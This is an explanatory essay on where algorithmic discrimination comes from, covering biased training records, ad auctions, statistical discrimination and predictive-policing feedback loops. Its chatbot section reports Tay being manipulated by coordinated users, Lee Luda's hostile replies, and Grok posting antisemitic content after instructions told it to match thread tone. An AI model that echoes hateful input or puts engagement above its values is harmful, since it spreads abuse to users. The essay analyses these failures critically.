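Bias in a word embedding is weaker evidence about discrimination, because an embedding affects no one until somebody builds it into a product, such as a search tool that ranks CVs by how close their words are to "engineer". Researchers have since tested language models more directly, for instance on hiring decisions and on how they judge speakers of different dialects. Models can also amplify the bias they absorb. Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that image-recognition models trained on gender-biased photographs were more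 biased than the photographs.

### Records of past decisions

An organisation that wants to automate a decision often has years of its own decisions on file, and a model trained on them can copy any prejudice in them, as Franglen's program did at St George's.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual modern example. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Five people familiar with the project described it to him. The team trained its models on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

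By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs neutrally between the sexes. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms as neutral, but the programs could still have sorted candidates by some other proxy for sex. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Dastin also reported that the technology returned results almost at random.

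A shortage of women in the files, which people often blame for the penalty, need not cause one. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. Marking down the word "women's" would not have improved a model's predictions of who was hired. If Amazon had instead hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would have predicted rejection, and the model would have reproduced the women's lower chances, whatever had caused them.

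A shortage is enough, however, if the model scores how closely a CV resembles those of existing engineers. Goodman describes the tool this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, and says such matching makes reproducing the current workforce "virtually guaranteed". Amazon never published the label that its models learned to predict. If Goodman is right, the discrimination should be attributed at least half to the designers' decision to look for candidates who resembled existing engineers.

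### Clicks and ratings

Systems also learn from people's behavior, including their clicks and ratings. A search engine or online shop records which links visitors click and shows the popular ones more often. If passengers tend to give drivers with foreign accents four stars instead of five, a taxi company that offers its best shifts to the drivers with the highest average ratings passes on the passengers' prejudice without recording anyone's accent.

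In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney studied the ads that Google placed beside searches for people's names. She had seen an ad reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" beside her own name. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral ads from the same company, although its database held arrest records under all three names.

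To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people with first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Latoya, or mostly to white babies, such as Emma and Geoffrey. In September and October 2012 she searched for each name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. On Reuters.com, 60% of the Instant Checkmate ads beside Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% beside white-identifying names. On Google.com, 92% of the ads beside Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% beside white-identifying names.

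On Google.com, Instant Checkmate's ads also appeared more often beside Black-identifying names (366 times) than white-identifying ones (66 times), a difference the percentages don't show. Results also varied by name. "Dustin", a mostly white name, brought up arrest ads on Reuters.com 81% of the time, and "Imani", a mostly Black name, brought up neutral ones 75% of the time.

Google's method for choosing between ads could have turned the public's behaviour into this pattern. An advertiser could supply several wordings for the same search. Google gave each an equal chance at first, then gradually favoured whichever drew more clicks, because it earned money only when somebody clicked. If 3 in 100 people clicked the arrest wording beside Black-identifying names and 2 in 100 clicked the neutral one, Google would eventually show the arrest wording beside those names most of the time. Predictive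 policing can involve a similar feedback loop, in which past results determine where the system searches next.

Sweeney offered this as only one possible explanation. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the arrest wordings more often for Black-identifying names, though its founders told her they gave Google the same text for groups of last names, not first names. Google also stored ads to deliver them quickly, which might have favoured wordings it had already loaded. Several of these causes might also have combined. She had no records of who clicked on which ads, so she could not tell which explanation was right.

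Her data do show that the public cannot have been the only cause. Instant Checkmate's three largest competitors also sold criminal records, but none of their ads on Reuters.com used the word "arrest". Eight of the 18 wordings Instant Checkmate ran there used it. By clicking, the public could only choose among wordings that an advertiser had written. A click is also poorer evidence of prejudice than an insult, since somebody might click on an arrest ad out of worry for a friend.

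### Conversations with users

Some chatbots have learned from the people talking to them, or from conversations that people thought were private. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data. Microsoft said that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it. Tay would also keep records of conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Microsoft's chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had already been talking to 15 million people.

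Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said the company had built in a lot of filtering and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

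Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was, so it is hard to tell how much Tay had learned. Some of the worst posts were probably not learned. Tay would repeat users' comments, and MIT Technology Review thought this had caused some of the trouble. A program that repeats an insult on request absorbs the user's words only for a moment, through a feature its developers provided. Other posts seem to have been Tay's own combinations, and those are better evidence that it picked up prejudice from users.

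The Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also called Iruda, absorbed most of its data before its public release. The start-up Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it gained more than 750,000 users in under a month. It soon made hostile remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January 2021.

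South Korea's privacy regulator later found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, a messaging app, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company had collected the messages through two other apps, one of which analysed couples' chats to estimate how affectionate they were. The chatbot chose its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a hostile reply could be something a woman had once sent to a partner or friend.

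People disagreed at the time about whether the new users had corrupted Luda. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a personalisation feature let users train the chatbot, and some trained it to produce hate speech. *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (The Korea Herald, 2021) reported that Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that it was another Tay and said the company did not immediately feed users' conversations back into its learning system. The regulator's findings make Kim's account more plausible, because a chatbot that selects from a fixed store of replies can produce offensive ones without learning anything new. Users still had some influence, since what they wrote affected which replies it chose.

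Kim also said he had expected people to abuse the chatbot. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords, and during testing it added filters whenever it found a discriminatory expression, according to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Kim conceded that keywords could not stop every inappropriate conversation. A sentence may call somebody disgusting without using a blocked word. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for breaches of privacy law, not for the chatbot's remarks. In June 2025 a Seoul court also awarded users up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

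### Whether learning from the public is itself a design choice

Microsoft decided to let Tay learn from strangers on Twitter. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), three computer ethicists who had published similar warnings since 2008, argue that this decision was at fault more than the strangers were. Software that changes through its interactions "always has this sort of vulnerability", they write, so its developers should expect people to exploit it, even if they cannot predict the particular attack. They reject ignorance of a program's future behaviour as an excuse for releasing it, because developers who know they cannot predict that behaviour already have reason enough to take precautions.

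Miller and colleagues also suggest that Microsoft could have controlled what Tay learned from at first, recruited volunteers for the experiment, and had staff check Tay's posts before anybody else saw them. With such checks, the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded, and would have lost the large audience that made the attack worth attempting. Miller and colleagues compare Tay with Candid, a social media platform whose software also learned from the public but published nothing of its own. The software learned to classify users' posts as positive or negative and held back those that scored badly.

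This objection is convincing in Tay's case, because the alternatives would have taken little effort and still let Microsoft study conversation. It also applies to Lee Luda, but less easily. Scatter Lab's staff could not have read 100 million messages. The company could have used a smaller store of replies that they had read, but variety was part of the product's appeal.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a better test because the company's explanation involved both its own instructions and its users' posts. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions for Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was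 answering, and to reply engagingly and like a human. These instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company said it had identified the lines by ablation, removing parts of a system to see what changes. Grok read the earlier posts before replying, but it did not learn from users in the way Microsoft meant Tay to. Nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that the posts altered the model itself.

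Musk's own explanations put more weight on the public. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reported. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he blamed the data used to train the underlying model. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with written instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* instead traces the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model. It notes that the revised instructions still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

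The timing suggests that the instructions caused the outburst. X had plenty of extremist posts before 7 July, and xAI identified no sudden change in its users or training data that night. But the three lines of instructions that xAI published did not mention Jews or Hitler, so the hateful content must have come from elsewhere. Much of it probably came from the posts that Grok was answering. Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting, and in those cases its training text is the likelier source. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation does little harm among polite people, but it was reckless on X. xAI's sister company ran the site and knew what was on it.

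Supporters of the data view have a good reply to the general objection. Developers can choose whose data to use, but every available collection of human writing, decisions or behaviour contains some prejudice. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on news articles contain the familiar biases too. A company that wants a program to understand language has to train it on language people have used. The biases in word embeddings therefore come mainly from the public, since every realistic alternative would have produced similar ones. Tay's posts, however, came at least as much from Microsoft's decision to let it learn and publish without supervision.

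Developers are still responsible for selecting and cleaning their data despite this reply, because some sources are much worse than others. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* offers a method for tracing an embedding's bias back to the text that produced it, which could help a team decide what to remove. Removing text is a crude remedy, though. Harald Korneliussen, a reader of Narayanan's post, observed that an article complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it by putting the words side by side.

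Narayanan doubts that developers should try to remove such associations, because a word's associations are part of its meaning. He would leave the system's model of language intact and control how the system uses it, much as people can learn not to act on their prejudices. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, he calls for an explicit way of deciding which biases are acceptable. Many of those decisions would be hard. For example, most nurses are women, but recruiting software that used that association could still be unfair to a man applying for a nursing job.

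## The view that the most accurate or profitable choice is the source

A system can discriminate even if its designers were careful and its data were accurate. For example, a bank's most profitable threshold for approving loans will usually exclude a larger share of a group with a higher default rate. On this view, discrimination comes from optimisation, the search for the decision that scores highest on an objective. In *Sorry, Dave, I can't code that*, an article for the technology site The Register, Bradbury (2017) counted accuracy among the ways an algorithm can be biased, because an accurate picture of an unequal society includes the inequality. Cleaning the data or hiring more thoughtful programmers would not remove this kind of bias.

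Economists worked out much of the argument in the 1970s, when they asked why employers who cared only about profit might treat equally able workers differently.

### Discrimination that costs money and discrimination that saves it

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker described discrimination as a taste, meaning that some people dislike dealing with members of a group and will give up income to avoid it. The textbook publisher CCCOnline gives the example of landlords who rent only to people of one race, even though they could charge more if they rented to everyone. An employer with such a taste might turn away a worker whose work is worth £100 a day and hire one whose work is worth £90 for the same wage. A rival without the taste could hire the better worker and make more money. Aigner and Cain (1977) point out in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that Becker's theory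 implies that employers who discriminate less will eventually drive the others out of business.

Statistical discrimination, the use of group averages to judge individuals, does not require the taste for discrimination that Becker described. Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the employer may want only to make money but cannot see how skilled each applicant is. Accurate averages help the employer make fewer costly mistakes. Competition therefore rewards statistical discrimination, though it should punish Becker's kind. Aigner and Cain argue that it should also punish employers with false beliefs about groups, who will overpay some workers and overlook others. If they are right, the generalisations that survive in a competitive market will mostly be accurate.

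### Phelps's rule

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, set out the best-known version of the idea in three pages. An employer wants to know an applicant's ability, *q*, but sees only a test score, *y*. The score equals ability plus an error, *u*, which averages zero and has nothing to do with ability:

*y* = *q* + *u*

The reliability of the test, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability:

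*r* = variance of *q* ÷ (variance of *q* + variance of *u*)

A perfect test has a reliability of 1, and a test that measures only luck has a reliability of 0. Suppose somebody scores ten points above their group's average. Some of those ten points probably reflect ability and the rest good luck. If ability and error both follow the usual bell curve, the part that reflects ability is, on average, *r* times the ten points. The employer's best estimate is therefore:

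estimated ability = group average + *r* × (test score − group average)

Collecting the two terms that contain the group average gives Phelps's rule:

estimated ability = (1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × test score

Suppose the reliability is 0.6, and two groups have average abilities of 60 and 50. One applicant from each group scores 70. The employer estimates the ability of the applicant from the first group at 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66, and that of the applicant from the second at 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. With a cutoff of 64, the employer accepts the first applicant and rejects the second, although their scores are the same.

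To reach an estimate of 64, applicants from the first group need a score of about 66.7 and applicants from the second need about 73.3. Moving the cutoff does not change this difference of 6.7 points, but using a more reliable test shrinks it. With a reliability of 0.9, the difference falls to 1.1 points, because the employer has less reason to rely on the group average.

If the averages are correct, the employer's beliefs about the groups are accurate. People who score 70 have an average ability of 66 in the first group and 62 in the second, and an employer who ignored the difference would hire slightly less able people overall. The rejected applicant may still be more able than the accepted one. A machine learning model can learn much the same rule without anyone writing it down, even if it has only proxies for race and sex.

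The rule can also disadvantage a group whose average ability is no lower. Suppose both groups average 55, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. An applicant who scores 75 gets an estimate of 71 in the first group and 65 in the second. For a score of 35, the estimates are 39 and 45. Because the test is less reliable for the second group, the employer's estimates for its members stay closer to the average. This harms the second group most when there are few places. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which employers have more information about one group. As the number of candidates for each job grows, the probability that this group takes every job approaches 1. A system that picks ten people to interview out of thousands may therefore exclude a group mainly because it has less reliable information about them.

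Economists disagree about how much of the discrimination in labour markets the theory explains. Aigner and Cain found it "disconcerting" that Phelps began by assuming a difference in ability between groups. They defined economic discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, whereas Phelps's employers pay each worker according to the productivity that the evidence predicts. If the groups differ only in how reliable that evidence is, they earn the same average wage, unless employers also dislike risk and pay less when they are unsure. Aigner and Cain concluded that such theories probably do not account for most discrimination at work. Lang and Lehmann later found in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* that no single theory explained the racial gaps in both wages and employment.

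The economist William Spriggs regarded the concept as an example of racism entering economic theory, Quartz reports, because it presents bigoted beliefs as conclusions that people have drawn from observing groups. This is a serious objection to excusing human employers, who can easily mistake a prejudice for an observation. It is weaker against the mathematical result, which applies whenever the averages are right.

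### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1973 how employers' beliefs could make groups that started out the same differ. In his model, employers must pay to find out whether a worker has a skill, and they recover the cost by paying skilled workers less than they produce. Suppose a skilled worker produces £100 a day and checking costs the equivalent of £10 a day for each person hired. If half of a group has the skill, competing employers can pay its skilled members £80. If only a quarter has it, they can pay £60, because each skilled worker has to cover the cost of checking more unskilled ones. The lower wage gives members of that group less reason to learn the skill.

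Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed the idea in 1993. In a simplified version of their model, a skilled job pays £10,000 more than an unskilled one, and people can pay for training to qualify. The cost varies between people, but its distribution is the same in both groups: 25% of people could train for under £2,000, and 75% for under £6,000. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they give a test. Of the trained applicants, 20% pass clearly and 80% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 40% get an unclear result and 60% fail. A trained worker in the skilled job earns the employer as much as an untrained one would lose, so employers hire anyone who is more likely than not to have trained.

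Suppose employers believe that 75% of one group has trained. An applicant from that group with an unclear result then has an 86% chance of being trained, so employers hire everyone who does not fail. Training raises a person's chance of getting the job from 40% to 100%, which is worth £6,000 on average, and 75% of the group trains, as employers believed. Suppose employers also believe that only 25% of another group has trained. An applicant from that group with an unclear result has a 40% chance of being trained, so employers hire only those who pass clearly. Training then raises a person's chance of getting the job from zero to 20%, which is worth £2,000, and 25% of the group trains, again as employers believed.

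In this example, records of the two groups would show a real difference in training, and an AI model that learned from them would be accurate. An employer who ignored the difference would lose money on workers from the second group with unclear results. Yet the difference exists only because employers expect it. Fang and Moro note that workers and employers would do better if both groups were in the favourable position, so the choices that are best for each employer together produce a poor result for everyone. The economic model doesn't explain which group ends up worse off, which economists usually attribute to history.

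### Amazon's same-day delivery map

In April 2016 Bloomberg compared the racial makeup of neighbourhoods with the coverage of Amazon's free same-day delivery. The service came with Prime membership, which cost every customer $99 a year. MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered neighbourhood. Amazon also left out the Bronx in New York and three ZIP codes in Boston's Roxbury district, although it delivered to all the areas around Roxbury. About 59% of Roxbury's residents were Black and 15% were white, according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston*. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) recounts that the reporters were counting potential customers for a holiday shopping story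 when one of them noticed that Chicago's South Side was missing from the coverage area.

Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. The company had started with ZIP codes where many people already belonged to Prime, according to GeekWire. Amazon's other stated factors included distance to a warehouse, local demand and the availability of carriers (Brueck, 2016, in Fortune). *We offer every customer the same price* (CrystalDave, 2016), on the forum MetaFilter, reproduces a passage in which Bloomberg called the approach logical in terms of cost and efficiency. Bloomberg added that the approach could deepen old inequalities in cities where most members lived in white neighbourhoods.

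Amazon agreed within a week to extend same-day delivery to Roxbury (Darrow, 2016, *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury*). After pressure from members of Congress, it also promised full coverage in the other cities, but said it first had to hire more delivery staff (Fortune, 2016, *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas*). The need for extra staff suggests that fairness did have a cost. It is less clear that the original map was the most profitable. Drivers were already delivering all around Roxbury, and Brueck reports that some excluded areas had incomes as high as covered ones. Amazon published no figures showing what it had saved by excluding them.

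### An advertisement for science careers

Online advertising offers better evidence, because researchers can buy ads and see who receives them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A small careers website ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with 45% more views by men than by women.

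Women clicked on 0.17% of the ads they saw and men on 0.13%, so Facebook had not learned that women were uninterested. Lambrecht and Tucker also could not attribute the gap to a shortage of women on Facebook, since women used it more actively than men. They then used World Bank figures on women's education, employment and legal equality to check whether the system had absorbed local prejudice, and found that the gap was no larger in countries that scored badly.

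They favored an explanation based on price. Advertisers compete in an auction each time Facebook has a space to fill. Suppose the careers site offers up to 20 cents for a click from anyone, and a clothing shop offers 25 cents for women and 15 cents for men. Other things being equal, the careers site wins the auctions for men and loses those for women. Facebook suggested bidding about 5 cents more on average to reach women, and the premium was largest for women between 25 and 44. One reason may be that women were more likely to buy, since an online retailer's records showed that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts.

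The careers site paid about 12 cents a click for both sexes. This is consistent with this explanation, because the site had set the same maximum for both and so would have lost the more expensive auctions. Tucker told Scientific American (*Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*) that an algorithm that minimises cost will avoid showing ads to women when women cost more to reach.

Men also accounted for more of the views when the researchers ran similar ads on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, though, men were more likely to click, so users' interests may have contributed there. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions and called their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

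Their result also limits Becker's optimism about competition. In Becker's theory, a fair-minded employer profits because other employers have left good workers available at low wages. The careers site, by contrast, had to pay more to treat women equally, because shops with no interest in science careers wanted the same women's attention.

### Facebook's budgets and pictures

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly by running one ad, aimed at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. Since only the budget had changed, this is strong evidence that the market alone can skew an audience by sex. A charity that could afford only a small campaign would reach more men than women without choosing to.

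The content of an ad had a larger effect. With equal budgets and the same targeting, Facebook delivered an ad about bodybuilding to an audience over 75% male, and one about cosmetics to an audience over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. To test whether users' reactions were the cause, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the researchers targeted all US adults, the invisible male pictures still reached an audience close to 60% male, against about 45% for the female ones. Facebook was evidently classifying pictures automatically and predicting who would respond before anyone had reacted to them.

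The researchers then advertised real job listings. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so they used voter records from North Carolina to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's breakdown by region. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. All the job ads ran at the same time with the same targeting and budget, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. Facebook's predictions about who would find each job relevant must therefore have contributed to the differences in audience.

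The job results support the view less clearly than the budget results do. Facebook presumably learned what men and women respond to from its users' past behaviour, so data absorbed from the public would be part of the cause. The accuracy of its predictions is also uncertain. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads partway through, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, but neither sex's click rate changed significantly. If poor predictions caused the skew, it was an error, and correcting it might have brought advertisers more clicks.

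In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor discussed a ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminates by sex when it shows job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had advertised real vacancies on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures, and Facebook still showed them selectively to men or women.

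### What an optimiser leaves out

*The Ethical Algorithm*, by the University of Pennsylvania computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, gives the clearest statement of this view for machine learning. It argues that an optimiser accounts only for the values that people write into its objective. In Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns imagines a developer who asks for the most accurate lending model. If a discriminatory model is one percent more accurate, he says, the software will select it "because you didn't tell it otherwise".

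As a remedy, Kearns and Roth propose stating the missing value precisely. Suppose one lending model is right 85% of the time and approves one group 12 percentage points less often than another. A second model is right 84% of the time, with a gap of 3 points. Software set to maximise accuracy selects the first. If the developer subtracts a fifth of a point from each model's score for every point of its gap, the first scores 82.6 and the second 83.4, so the software selects the second. Limiting the gap to 5 points, for example, would have the same result. Developers must also decide which gap to measure, since some common measures of fairness conflict.

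Kearns told Daniel Akst of The Pennsylvania Gazette that if the most accurate model discriminates, removing the discrimination must, by definition, lower accuracy. He added that people who refuse to look at the trade-off may do worse on both accuracy and fairness than they need to.

Meta's attempt to change its own objective supports this. In 2022 it settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, and then built a Variance Reduction System to even out who saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the disparities, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached. The settlement also allowed Meta to narrow a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group. The researchers then tried their own method, which reached more people in every group and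 cost advertisers less than Meta's system did, so much of the apparent cost of fairness came from Meta's method.

### Whether somebody always chose the objective

People chose the goal in each of these cases. Amazon decided to favour areas with many Prime members, and Facebook decided to reward bids and predicted interest. Kearns himself insists that people design algorithms and remain responsible for them. A critic can therefore say that when an optimal decision conflicts with fairness, the source is still a designer's choice.

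This is true of responsibility, but the cases differ in practice. Some disparities disappear when designers pursue their own purpose more carefully. The hospitals that Obermeyer and colleagues studied wanted to help patients with complex needs, and a label based on illness served that purpose better than one based on cost. Phelps's employer can't correct the disparity this way. Anyone who wants able workers and has only an imperfect test will gain from using accurate group averages, and changing the cutoff will not close the gap. To close it, the employer must either pay for better information or accept slightly worse hires. The conflict follows from a goal that nearly every employer shares, so calling it a design choice explains little about its origin.

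Amazon's map fits the critic's description much better. The company could have launched the service across a whole city at once, and it quickly changed its plan when people complained. It gave up some money to do so, but nothing about delivering parcels had forced it to leave out Roxbury.

The careers site wanted its science careers ad shown to both men and women, but only Facebook could change how its auction divided the views. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance with a separate campaign for each sex, Facebook rejected the ads, citing federal employment law. They suggested that platforms let advertisers ask for an equal distribution. A platform that can offer this option and declines to has made a design choice. Even with the option, someone would still have to pay the higher price of reaching women.

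## Systems that create group differences by learning from their own choices

In most of the cases so far, the groups differed in something that affected the objective, such as how often they defaulted or how much it cost to reach them. An optimiser that learns only from the options it picks can also discriminate between groups that do not differ at all. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) explain in *Hiring as Exploration* that a firm looking for the best workers has to balance exploitation, which is choosing people from groups with a proven record, with exploration, which is choosing people from under-represented groups to learn how good they are. A program that explores too little may never get the data to show that the people it rejected were as good as the people it hired.

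Suppose a program hires one person at a time from two groups, A and B, and people from both succeed 80% of the time. The program isn't given this rate, so it estimates each group's rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2), which starts both groups at one half. It always hires from the group with the higher estimate. Its first hire comes from A and fails, which lowers A's estimate to one third. The program then hires from B, whose estimate soon rises towards 80%. It will hire from A again only if B's estimate falls below one third, which has about a 4% chance of ever happening, so about 96% of the time it never hires anyone else from A.

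Further hires would have corrected an overestimate of B, but nothing corrects the program's underestimate of A, because it has stopped collecting evidence about A. Since people from B are just as good, the mistake doesn't reduce the number of successful hires, and an objective that counts only successful hires doesn't reward checking for it. The program therefore keeps relying on a false average, whereas the averages Phelps's employer relied on were true.

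### Sending police where they have already found crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where officers should patrol. The records contain only the crimes that residents reported or officers found, and officers find crimes where they patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest suppliers of such software, to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and it assumes that crimes lead to more crimes nearby, as earthquakes lead to aftershocks. Lum and Isaac counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city for extra patrols in 2011.

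For comparison, the study estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Drug use was fairly even across the city, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary of the study from the human rights research group HRDAG, Oakland's police had not used the algorithm this way.

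Unequal records alone could explain that disparity. To see whether the software would make it worse, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation demonstrates the feedback loop but doesn't measure how strong it would be in a real city.

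Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people often use drugs away from home. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. They also replied that the feedback loop would occur even if their estimates of where drug users live were wrong. They are right about the loop, but the comparison between Black and white residents depends on those estimates.

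Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the loop occurs. They modelled one officer covering two areas, using an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and A's share of future patrols.

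If the areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value is equally likely, so the share is as likely to end up close to 90% as close to 50%. A small difference in crime rates has a more extreme effect. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn's share for B approaches 100%, although patrols in proportion to crime would spend only about 52% of their time there.

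Residents' reports reduce the problem because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. In the same example, A should get about 48% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46% if reports and officers' discoveries carry equal weight, 38% if reports carry a tenth as much weight as discoveries, and none if the system ignores reports. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which is optimistic.

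The proposed correction leaves some of the crimes that officers discover out of the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, officers find nine times as many crimes in A, but the system keeps only 10% of them and 90% of B's, so the two areas add equally to the data. Survey researchers use a similar method, giving less weight to people they were more likely to pick. Police could apply the correction without changing the prediction software, since it only filters the data that goes into it.

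Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with Oakland's figures. One test compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, and the area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. Without the correction, the urn used only crimes that officers discovered and sent every patrol to that area. With the correction, it settled close to the right share. The correction also brought PredPol's algorithm closer to the right share on average, though its predictions remained noisy. The correction may fail if officers are more likely to notice or record the same offence in one area than in another. It also can't recover information about an area that officers have stopped visiting.

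### False beliefs from sensible choices

More sophisticated systems do explore, but they can still produce inaccurate estimates of groups' success rates. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated a well-regarded method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and chooses the group with the highest value. A group with few results has a wide range, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high enough for the group to be chosen again.

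The psychologists ran 50 simulated games of 40 rounds each, with four groups that all had a 90% success rate. The program tended to choose one group repeatedly and rate it above the others. Choosing groups at random produced more accurate estimates. When the groups had success rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, the program found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. The best possible strategy for a game of fixed length gave results consistent with Thompson sampling. A better optimiser will not necessarily form fairer estimates, because a system whose current choice succeeds nine times in ten has little to gain from learning about the other groups.

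People behaved in much the same way in two online experiments with 2,404 participants. In the first, they chose business partners from four invented groups in the fictional Toma City, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each successful partnership earned them one point, worth a cent. After 40 rounds, they estimated how often each group would help and rated its warmth and competence. Participants formed different impressions of groups that were equally helpful.

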